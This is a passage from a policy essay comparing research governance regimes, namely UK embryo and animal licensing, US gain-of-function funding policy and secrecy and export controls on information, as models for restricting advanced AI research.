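Even with a licence, nobody in the United Kingdom may keep a human embryo developing in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes first. The streak is a groove that marks the start of gastrulation, when a single layer of cells turns into three and the body's main axis forms. Going past the limit is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

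The 14-day limit comes from the Warnock Committee, a government inquiry that reported in 1984 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Before this stage an embryo can still split into twins, which some people took to mean that no individual yet existed. Warnock also had a practical reason for choosing a number of days, which BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) gives as "everyone can count up to 14". An inspector can check a laboratory's dated records against the limit without deciding when an embryo becomes a person.

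For a quarter of a century the limit had little practical effect, because embryos did not survive nearly that long outside the body. In 2016 two teams kept them alive for 12 or 13 days, and monkey embryos have since reached about 27 days. Many biologists want to study the period between the second and fourth weeks, when the first organs form and many congenital disorders begin. From about 28 days, researchers can use tissue that patients donate after a miscarriage or abortion, but earlier tissue is very hard to get.

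In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit on human embryo research to 28 days. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that its chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the recommendation at a conference marking forty years since the Warnock report. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) finished an 18-month review and recommended a slightly longer legal maximum of 30 days, because the extra time would give researchers a better chance of observing the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord.

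The law has not changed, and the HFEA says the government made no progress on reforming the 1990 Act in 2025–26. It is unclear whether Parliament will take up the new recommendation.

### Three licences for animal research

Animal research is a better test of whether a state could review research in a large field, because eighteen embryo projects and a handful of restricted experiments a year are too few to prove it. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 applies to any scientific procedure that may cause a living vertebrate, or an octopus or squid, at least as much pain or distress as a properly inserted needle. Each procedure requires a licence for the person, the project and, normally, the place. The figures below cover England, Scotland and Wales and come from the Animals in Science Regulation Unit, the part of the Home Office that runs the system.

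| Licence | What it authorises | Active at the end of 2024 | New in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishment | A place, such as a university or a drug company's laboratory | 134 | 2 |
| Project | A programme of work and the procedures within it | 2,315 | 472 |
| Personal | One person to carry out particular procedures on particular kinds of animal, under supervision at first | 13,311 | 2,164 |

Only the project licence requires a review of the science. An inspector weighs the expected harm to the animals against the likely benefit of the work, and checks whether the researchers could replace the animals, use fewer of them or make them suffer less. The unit aims to review a new application in 40 working days, or 55 if it is complex. Ministers can get advice from an independent committee on the hardest cases, which include experiments on wild-caught primates, severe procedures on dogs and anything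 that raises a novel or contentious issue.

The licensing side had the equivalent of only 8.2 full-time inspectors at the end of 2024. Besides the 472 new projects, the unit approved 905 changes to existing ones, or almost 170 project decisions per inspector in a year, not counting work on the other two licences. The totals alone do not show whether the inspectors were very efficient or their reviews were somewhat cursory.

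This workload is possible because the state approves whole programmes, and licensed staff then carry out hundreds or thousands of procedures within each programme's terms. The Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) records 2.64 million procedures in 2024, or about 1,100 for every active project licence, although nearly half of the total is the breeding of genetically altered animals. An AI regime would probably also have to approve programmes, because a large laboratory runs far too many small training experiments for anyone to approve each one.

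The number of procedures fell again in 2025, to 2.54 million, the lowest under the Act. Licensing does not explain the whole decline. The Home Office points to the changing focus of research, the economic climate and new technology, and the number rose for more than a decade after 2001 under the same three-licence system.

### Fixed limits and case-by-case judgment

A fixed limit is easier to enforce than a requirement that an experiment's benefits justify its harms. An HFEA inspector can usually tell from a dated record whether a laboratory has broken the 14-day limit, but no record can show whether a study of cancer in mice is worth the suffering it causes. With a fixed limit, scientists also know in advance what they may do. The limit protects the regulator from pressure to approve a promising application, because its officials cannot make exceptions.

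People outside science seem to value a limit set in law. The Nuffield Council's working group consulted 110 members of the public. It considered options from banning embryo research altogether to dropping the legal maximum and letting the HFEA set a limit for each project, according to *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the review. The group's chair, Sarah Devaney, said that having a cap had contributed enormously to public trust. Participants supported a longer limit, still set by Parliament, but were less keen on 56 days, which the group also considered.

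In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor argues that the 14-day limit had "little if any effect" when Parliament adopted it, and that scientists called for a change as soon as it began to matter. Smajdor suspects that the limit was only a symbol of what the public would accept, and notes that the scientists who promise medical benefits from a longer limit stand to gain most directly from it.

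The timing supports this criticism up to a point. The HFEA asked for an extension only eight years after embryos first came close to the limit, but Parliament has not granted one. For ten years the law has prevented experiments that some scientists very much want to do, and nobody has reported a British laboratory breaking it. The bioethicist Ben Hurlbut argues in the same Chinese report that benefits do not settle the matter. Societies forbid some experiments on people even when the subjects consent and the results would certainly be useful.

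Case-by-case review handles varied experiments better than a fixed rule does. No single number could separate acceptable animal experiments from unacceptable ones, since the same operation might be justified in a study of paralysis and pointless in another project. But the decisions depend on the experts who make them, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether standards are falling. Case-by-case judgment can also turn into something like a fixed rule, as it has with drug resistance in the United States.

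The two methods work well together, and Britain already combines them in embryo research by requiring that a project be necessary and that it stop at 14 days. Under the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' proposal, researchers who wanted to continue after day 14 would have to argue for a stopping point suited to their own project. The HFEA would make that date a binding condition of the licence, and nobody could go past 30 days. MIRI's bands for training runs similarly require individual approval in the middle and prohibit runs at the top.

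An embryo at day 14 today has reached roughly the same stage as one at day 14 in 1990, so the 14-day limit still marks the point Parliament intended and needs revision only if people change their minds about what it should permit. A compute limit, however, would need regular revision just to keep its original meaning, because training methods improve.

### Embryos that are not quite embryos

The embryo limit is meaningful only for research on ordinary embryos. Since Parliament passed the Act, scientists have learned to use stem cells to grow structures that resemble parts of an embryo, without an egg, sperm or fertilisation. These structures are usually called stem cell-based embryo models.

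Cloning had already exposed a similar gap. The 1990 Act originally defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and cloning involves no fertilisation. In 2001 an anti-abortion group persuaded the High Court that the Act therefore did not cover cloned human embryos, and Parliament hurriedly made it a crime to place one in a woman. Higher courts reversed the ruling, reasoning that Parliament had meant to regulate all live human embryos, however they were created. In 2008 Parliament broadened the wording to include an egg undergoing any process "capable of resulting in an embryo".

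That wording still assumes that an embryo comes from an egg, but embryo models start from stem cells. A court might decide that a sufficiently complete model is a live human embryo, but there is no agreed test for how complete it would have to be. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that the United Kingdom has no specific legal framework for research on embryo models.

If a court or Parliament applied the 14-day rule to embryo models, counting days would not work well, because a model can skip early stages and its age is a poor guide to its development. Some models called gastruloids closely resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days. The rule's other limit, the appearance of the primitive streak, could forbid a gastruloid that lacks the tissues needed to implant in a womb and has no prospect of becoming a fetus, yet permit a model that imitated a later stage without forming a streak.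 The models are also becoming more complete. Most gastruloids lack the region where the brain develops, but in 2025 researchers described a way to grow a brain-like part.

Case-by-case review does not solve this problem, because the HFEA can review only what the Act puts under its authority. If a model is not legally an embryo, its maker does not need a licence, and the tests of purpose and necessity do not apply. For now, scientists are largely supervising themselves. Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, and the Progress Educational Trust, a charity, proposed a voluntary code of practice in 2024, and the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) has issued guidelines. *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (Greely, 2022) treats the models as a separate problem that may need its own limits.

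A legal definition of AI training could become outdated in the same way, and probably sooner. MIRI's draft would allow the Director-General to change what counts as restricted research immediately, subject to later approval. That would close gaps much faster than Parliament can, but researchers would be less certain whether their work was lawful.

### How the limit spread without a treaty

No treaty contains the 14-day rule. A US government ethics board suggested the limit in 1979, but Britain's Act was the first comprehensive law to include it. Other countries copied the number as they wrote their own rules. By 2017 it was law in more than a dozen countries, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (2017). Greely describes how it spread elsewhere through ethical guidelines. *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension*, in Science Focus, lists the United States, Japan, China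 and the Netherlands among the countries that follow it.

The legal force of the 14-day limit on embryo research varies widely between countries. A British scientist who ignores it could go to prison. In the United States, no federal statute sets the limit, and scientists follow it because their institutions and professional bodies expect them to. China included it in ministry guidelines on stem cell research in 2003. Germany went further than Britain and banned all research that destroys embryos.

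The limit was easy to copy because it was a single number with a published justification, and it let governments permit a controversial science while visibly limiting it. Scientists had reasons to accept it too, since the alternative in many countries was a ban. Above all, they gave up almost nothing at the time. No laboratory could reach 14 days, so a country that adopted the limit did not fall behind one that had not. An international limit on advanced AI research would begin in much less favourable conditions, because it would stop work that companies are already doing and that governments regard as strategically valuable.

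No international rule obliges countries to keep the 14-day limit, now that it has begun to matter. In 2021 the ISSCR relaxed the limit in its guidelines, which scientists in many countries use. Bristows' *Human embryo research* reports that the Health Council of the Netherlands has recommended a 28-day limit. The Netherlands or the United Kingdom could change its law without anyone else's consent, and inspectors cannot check laboratories in other countries.

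So far there is little sign that scientists are rushing to do this work in the most permissive countries. The reviews for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found no study that had kept human embryos past 14 days, even in places where the law might allow it. Scientists may be showing restraint, but the difficulty of the work may also be a reason, since the best-known experiments stopped at 12 or 13 days and the methods still do not fully reproduce normal development.

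## Review as a condition of public funding

Embryologists may have kept to the 14-day limit partly because they could not yet culture embryos for longer. But in 1974, molecular biologists agreed to stop doing experiments that already worked. The rules that followed applied to institutions that took money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and did not require a licence. Outside the select agent programme, the United States has mostly overseen risky biology this way ever since.

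### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

By 1974 biologists could cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. The usual recipient was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses. Nobody had the legal power to enforce the request, but laboratories appear to have complied.

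About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to end the pause. Most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk, for example by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. A few experiments would still have to wait. NIH turned these principles into guidelines in 1976, and institutions that wanted its funding had to set up local biosafety committees to review the work.

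Those committees still exist. NIH (2026) lists its current and proposed rules. Under the current rules, an institution must register its committee, update the entry every year, and report significant accidents and violations within 30 days. It must report some exposures immediately, including possible exposures in high-containment laboratories.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can organise a pause quickly and without a law, but much weaker evidence that they would give up a line of research. The pause lasted about seven months, only a small number of laboratories had mastered the technique, and nobody was yet selling a product made with it. Participants also expected to resume work once they had agreed on precautions.

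Influenza researchers later did something similar. In 2011, scientists announced that they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that researchers then voluntarily halted such work until January 2013. They too were waiting for rules and public discussion before resuming the work.

In early 1977, within a year of the NIH guidelines that replaced the first pause, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team was racing others to clone the insulin gene. It destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The episode did no known harm, but it happened at an institution with a biosafety committee.

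The guidelines also did not cover companies that took no NIH money, though many followed them voluntarily. In the late 1970s, Congress considered bills to make the rules universal but did not pass one. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone who did this research in the city, including Harvard and private firms.

### From the 2014 pause to the 2025 suspensions

The bird flu controversy led the government to extend its oversight beyond gene splicing. In 2012 it adopted a policy on dual-use research, meaning research with legitimate purposes whose results could also cause serious harm. The policy applied to projects that involved both one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and one of seven kinds of result, such as making the agent easier to transmit. Few projects met both tests. In 2014 the government extended the duty of review to universities. The Washington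 Examiner's *US issues new rules for university germ research* reported at the time that officials had checked a few hundred projects involving the 15 agents and found a handful that needed special attention.

Later that year the Obama administration stopped funding gain-of-function experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially applied to 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. A framework adopted in 2017 replaced the pause with review by a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The framework covered only research likely to create or use an enhanced version of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

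That panel had reviewed only three projects by early 2023, partly because the funding agency decided which projects to send it. NIH staff had judged that bat coronavirus research they were funding, some of it at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, did not qualify for review. This decision became a major political issue after the Covid-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, although the pandemic's origin remains disputed.

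In May 2024, the Biden administration announced a policy intended to bring more research under review. It replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories and added threats to crops and livestock, according to ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) found cautious approval on both sides of the argument. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus but objected that the public would not see details of the projects under review.

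The 2024 policy was due to take effect in early May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement within 120 days. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) records that NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy two days later. Reason (2025) reported in September that the White House had missed its deadline, and the replacement came more than ten months late.

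In the meantime, NIH applied the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would terminate such projects run by foreign organisations in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest. Grant holders had less than two weeks in June to review their own work, and NIH (2025) refused to consider exceptions.

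| Measure | What brought a project under it | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual-use policy | One of 15 listed agents and one of seven kinds of result | A handful out of a few hundred checked by 2014 |
| 2014 funding pause | Gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS or MERS | 21 stopped, 10 of them later exempted |
| 2017 framework | Creating or using an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | 3 reviewed by early 2023 |
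| 2024 policy | Broad categories of agents and experiments | Practically none, because the 2025 order overtook it |
| 2025 executive order | Any of seven outcomes, with any infectious agent or toxin | More than 40 suspended and 172 more flagged |

The last row comes from the Treatment Action Group, a tuberculosis and HIV campaign organisation that drew on press reports and a leaked NIH letter. The 172 awards were candidates for suspension, and NIH may not have suspended them all.

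### The policy of July 2026

The replacement bears the date 20 July 2026, and the White House released it eight days later. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This means research with a biological agent that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

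1. making the agent more harmful
2. disrupting immunity to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an agent that has been extinct or eradicated

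The first outcome explicitly includes mirror organisms, which would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some biologists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Nobody has made one, and the research covered by this part of the ban is still some way from producing one.

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, may still receive money after review. Before applying for a grant, the scientist who leads the project must decide whether the work falls into either category and attest to the answer in writing. If it might, the scientist analyses the risks and benefits with an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A designated official at the institution certifies the application.

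The funding agency then checks the attestations and looks for projects the scientists have missed. If the agency wants to fund a potentially dangerous project, the institution must supply a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan has to change the experiment, rather than only improve containment, so that the work will not become dangerous gain-of-function research.

That material goes to a single review board for the whole government. The policy describes the board as independent and third-party, although federal agencies set it up and officials sit on it alongside outside experts. The board should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. In a declared emergency, or for work critical to national security, agencies can request a review of no more than 30 days.

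After a project starts, the institution's committee reviews it at least once a year. If the work turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours.

The board may randomly audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations, in which scientists declare that their work is not covered, but it could audit very few. Violators can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, a fraud law that allows triple damages and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. A knowingly false attestation could therefore cost a university much more than the grant.

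Under the policy, researchers may use federal money to design a dangerous organism on a computer unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. A plan to build the organism in a laboratory would come under the policy's rules. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology but has not banned the use of AI in hazardous projects.

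Funding conditions can also apply to research abroad. The policy prohibits grants for any life-science research that involves entities of concern. In other countries with weak oversight, a project that could pose a threat can receive money only after the agency has assessed the risk and the institution's ability to manage it. A foreign laboratory that wants American money must therefore meet American standards, even though American inspectors have no authority over it. However, a laboratory that declines the grant can continue its research without meeting those standards.

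### What is in force

The policy has several deadlines, although press reports gave mid-November 2026 as the starting date. Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to establish the review board and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions. They have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue their own implementing guidance, and institutions have the same 180 days to set up their committees.

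NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the projects it suspended in 2025 after flagging them as potentially dangerous will stay paused until the guidance and the review board are both in place. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still had the policy under future developments. It advised institutions to keep watching for guidance and listed none from NIH. By then, scientists whose projects NIH suspended in the summer of 2025 had waited well over a year for a procedure that might let them resume.

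The text is also unclear about which institutions must have a review committee. One passage requires a committee only at institutions whose federally funded work could become dangerous gain-of-function research, while another requires one at every institution with any federal life-science funding. A small college that studies plant growth might or might not need one.

### Outcomes instead of a list

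*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy closely follow the seven in the 2012 policy, which applied only to 15 listed agents. The 2024 policy had already expanded the range of agents, and the 2026 policy covers practically any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food, or damage equipment.

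Removing the list greatly increases the number of projects covered. Officials found a handful while the list was in place, but NIH suspended or flagged more than 200 without it. The comparison is rough, because the officials in 2025 were working under a president who wanted the research stopped, and they may have read the definition more broadly. But a definition based on outcomes doesn't limit how broadly officials can read it the way a list does.

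A rule based on outcomes can also cover risks that nobody thought to list. Such a rule might have applied to the mousepox experiment, at least once the mice began to die. Mousepox harms animals, so it counts as a biological agent, and the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. The policy's definition of serious consequences includes information hazards, so the result could qualify even though the virus does not infect people. An American team with a federal grant would have had to stop work and report the result within a day. By then the team would already have known how to make the virus, and the remaining question would have been whether to publish.

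The policy is difficult to apply because someone must predict the outcome of the research. It sets the threshold for "potential" at a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgment of relevant experts, and excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The funding ban applies at a "substantial risk", which the policy does not define. Two competent virologists could easily disagree about whether a project poses a substantial risk, and therefore about whether it should be reviewed or denied funding.

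MIRI's draft treaty has a worse version of the same problem, because progress toward superintelligence is much less specific than any of the seven biological outcomes. A virologist can at least test whether a virus spreads more easily between ferrets than it did before.

### Objections and replies

The main American society of microbiologists, ASM, supports oversight but argues that the policy's definitions are broad, its line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous, and its penalties are high (ASM 2026). It expects the policy to stop work that the country needs for the next outbreak. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

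The 2025 suspensions give these warnings some support. According to the Treatment Action Group, at least 22 of the first 40 or so suspended awards concerned tuberculosis, and many were basic studies of how the bacterium works. The outcome on drug resistance probably explains this. Tuberculosis researchers routinely grow resistant bacteria to find out how a drug works or why it fails, and a literal reading of that outcome could cover much of this work. The narrower select agent rules restrict such work only if the resistance could compromise control of the disease.

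The penalties could discourage research that the policy permits. A scientist can lose funding for failing to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result, as well as for lying about it. Scientists choosing between two projects may reasonably pick the one that no auditor could question, and the studies they decide against will not be recorded.

Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) collected similar criticism from people who work in infection prevention. One of them, Brenna Doran, asked what specific gap a new committee would fill. A reasonable answer is that, under the 2017 framework, the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else should review it, and the central panel saw only three projects. The new board will receive scientists' attestations and can check the negative ones.

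The government denies that it is obstructing science. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the HHS office for emergency preparedness, describes the policy as one clear standard that replaces several overlapping ones. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and a footnote to the definition of dangerous research lets officials weigh a project's contribution to vaccines or treatments against its possible harm. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director welcomed the first explicit prohibition on research that could significantly endanger American lives.

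Some independent experts have wanted stricter rules for years. Lipsitch cautiously supported the 2025 executive order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while several other scientists called its wording vague enough to cover low-risk studies with high potential benefits. These positions are compatible, because a government can be right to refuse to fund the creation of a more transmissible bird flu virus and still write a definition that stops useful work on tuberculosis.

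Experience could make the definition clearer, as it seems to have done for restricted experiments. The new board must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, which would help if it included the reasons for them. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, told Zimmer and Mueller that the success of the 2024 policy would depend on how health officials interpreted it. The 2026 policy depends on interpretation even more, because a laboratory can now lose five years of funding over a wrong interpretation.

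### Research without federal money

The duties currently depend on who funds the research and where it takes place, so a company that never applies for a federal grant can ignore most of them. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take further action by Congress. A working group is to explore options for private research.

| Source of money | Duty under the July 2026 policy |
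|---|---|
| Federal grant or contract | No dangerous gain-of-function research, and board review of potential cases |
| Private money, at an institution that also receives federal life-science funds | The institution must evaluate the research and report dangerous and potentially dangerous work every year, but may allow it |
| Private money, at an institution with no federal funds | No binding duty, although ignoring the standards may count against a later application |

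Most research universities fall into the first two rows, so the government should at least hear about risky work there. It has much less leverage over a company with its own investors. The horsepox synthesis at the University of Alberta shows how little a funding ban might achieve when a company funds the work. The virus no longer seems to exist in nature, so recreating it matches the seventh outcome. But the funder was Tonix, an American drug company, and the laboratory was in Canada, so the new policy would not have stopped the work.

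The select agent rules and export controls still apply to private laboratories, but they cover less research than the policy does. A company could therefore lawfully pay for some experiments that the government considers too dangerous to fund under any circumstances. British embryo law does not have this gap because it also covers privately funded research.

Senator Rand Paul has tried to give oversight a firmer legal basis. Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports that Paul has repeatedly introduced legislation for an independent oversight board. One version, the Risky Research Review Act, would bar agencies from funding high-risk life-science research without the board's approval. The board in the July policy only makes recommendations, and a later president could abolish it without going to Congress, just as Trump replaced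 the 2024 policy. Paul's board would be more durable, but it too would review only federally funded research, so the gap in oversight of privately funded research would remain.

NIH has proposed to replace the guidelines that came out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, contains a draft biosafety policy that covers naturally occurring pathogens, toxins and prions as well as genetically modified organisms. The policy is meant to prevent accidents and infections, and does not determine whether an experiment is worth doing. The federal government, the institution and the investigator would share oversight according to risk, with fewer formalities for low-risk work.

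The draft would also change the legal position of institutions. They now register their biosafety committees with NIH. Under the draft, they would submit a written assurance that they will follow the policy, and would need NIH to approve it every four years. For an institution that depends on NIH grants, this approval would be close to a licence, because NIH could withhold it. Institutions without NIH money would not need the approval.

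The draft applies to all biohazard research at any institution that receives NIH funding, whoever pays for the project. For privately funded work at universities, this makes it stricter on paper than the July policy. NIH asked the public for ways to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions the draft does not cover. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH was still considering the draft in late November. The rules would take effect six months after the final version appears.

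Another new funding condition affects private companies indirectly. In November, according to Harvard Medical School, NIH told its grant holders that from 13 July 2027 they must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the new national screening policy. From 11 October 2027 the same rule will apply to benchtop machines that make DNA. Because NIH-funded laboratories are important customers, suppliers will have a commercial reason to comply even if they never receive a grant. They could still sell unscreened DNA to privately funded buyers.

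Conditions on public funding work on universities because they need grants, and they also reach the suppliers that depend on selling to universities. The leading AI companies, however, pay for research mainly with investors' money and their own sales. A government could refuse to buy from companies that do forbidden research, but a company could accept losing those contracts if it expected the research to be worth more.

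## Legal control of research findings and know-how

Governments can also control research findings and know-how, regardless of who funded the work. This form of control matters most for AI algorithms, which are themselves information. In the United States, some nuclear information is classified from the moment it is created, an inventor who applies for a patent may be ordered to keep the invention secret, and sharing technology with a foreign colleague can require an export licence.

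### Nuclear information that is born secret

In the United States, information usually becomes secret when an official decides to classify it, and it must be information that the government owns, controls or has paid someone to produce. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) gives only two exceptions, for nuclear weapons information and patent applications.

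The nuclear exception goes back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power. Data left the category only if the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publication would not harm the country's defence and security. The definition did not depend on who had produced the data, so a physicist who worked out at home how to make part of a bomb, without government money or access to secret files, would hold Restricted Data. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

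Congress loosened the rules on nuclear information in 1954 to encourage nuclear power. The 1954 Act gave industry access to some Restricted Data and allowed officials to release information that posed no "undue risk" (Mark and Scher 2025). It also added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data. The government has since released a great deal, but the category still applies to universities and private companies. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025) is the main legal study of how this model might apply to AI. Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty.

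Prosecutors rarely use the Act against people who disclose Restricted Data, partly because a public trial might reveal more of it. In 2008 the FBI arrested Ben-Ami Kadish for having passed documents to Israel, some of them about nuclear weapons. Prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than under the Act.

Only one court has squarely considered whether the government can stop a private person from publishing born-secret information. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. In March, federal judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction against publication. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did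 not think it would let anyone build one at home.

The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeal court had ruled, a small newspaper called the *Press Connection* printed a letter from an amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, ending an injunction that had lasted about six months, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court ever decided whether the injunction was constitutional, or whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret.

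Supporters of research controls can fairly cite the case as proof that an American judge will sometimes block publication of a scientific article. The case also shows that such an order may achieve little, because this one failed once someone else had worked out the same facts and published them.

### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows defence agencies the patent applications that might affect security. If an agency decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Agencies can renew an order every year, with no limit on the number of renewals. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

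Secrecy orders vary in severity, according to *Invention Secrecy*, a collection of documents kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that campaigns against excessive secrecy. The mildest forbid only exports and let the inventor disclose the work for ordinary business, while the strictest forbid all disclosure and require secure storage. Inventors can claim compensation, but it may be modest. Two who sued the Air Force in 2014 settled for $63,000.

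Patent office figures collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show a sharp rise in new secrecy orders. Each fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders lifted | In force at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
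| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

In *Your patent sucks*, a video discussion of the orders, a speaker gives a later total of 6,543 and says that 18 private inventors received orders in fiscal 2025. Private inventors made up a larger share in 2018, when they received 43 of the 85 new orders. That year, the Federation of American Scientists (2018) described orders of this kind as constitutionally suspect and noted that the government had not released the criteria it was then using to screen applications.

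Secrecy orders can cover algorithms. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received one for an encryption device, and the government lifted it within months after protests. But the Invention Secrecy Act applies only to people who apply for a patent. The patent office never examines a training method that an AI company keeps as a trade secret, and a secrecy order would come too late for one that a researcher has already posted online.

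### Export licences and foreign colleagues

Export law can apply whether or not anyone seeks a patent. The Commerce Department licenses exports with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department licenses military ones. Both sets of rules cover know-how as well as goods. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives an example of such know-how, a company's confidential information on producing Nipah virus or the toxin ricin.

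Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, sharing such information with a Canadian colleague in a Manhattan office counts as an export to Canada. The Commerce Department does not require a licence for many biological exports to Canada and other allies. But the State Department requires one for almost any foreigner if the information concerns biological agents meant for military use, and that licence can take a month or more.

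Most university science falls outside these rules because they exclude published information, and the Commerce rules also exclude "fundamental research", broadly meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The policy behind this dates from the early 1980s, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union was collecting useful technology from universities. A National Research Council study concluded in 1982 that for most university research the benefits of openness outweighed the military harm. In 1985 President Reagan's directive NSDD-189 made it policy to keep fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify federally funded work where security required control.

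The exclusion depends on openness. A laboratory that intends to publish can usually discuss its results with foreign students, while a company that keeps the same results confidential may need a licence to do so. An AI research ban would need the opposite rule, because stopping dangerous methods from spreading would mean restricting the laboratory that publishes them.

The same feature complicates partial secrecy. If a journal cuts the sensitive methods from a paper, its authors may need an export licence to send the missing passages to scientists abroad. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, a 2018 analysis of the horsepox synthesis, notes that American controls would have kept the withheld parts of the H5N1 bird flu papers from foreign public health agencies.

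Export rules can also obstruct safety work. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and many of the best testers are foreign. Companies often finish testing within weeks, so an export licence that takes a month may arrive too late. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to run such tests. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a narrow exception for approved organisations. They would keep the underlying controls, because companies have a reason to test their models if they might be liable for what those models reveal to foreigners.

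### The Dutch bird flu case

The H5N1 papers also led to the best-known attempt to use export law against a scientific publication. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one of the teams that made the virus spread through the air between ferrets, and announced the result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark 2017) gives the fullest account of what followed. Fouchier's team prepared a paper for the American journal *Science*, and in December an American advisory board on biosecurity unanimously recommended removing some of the methods before publication.

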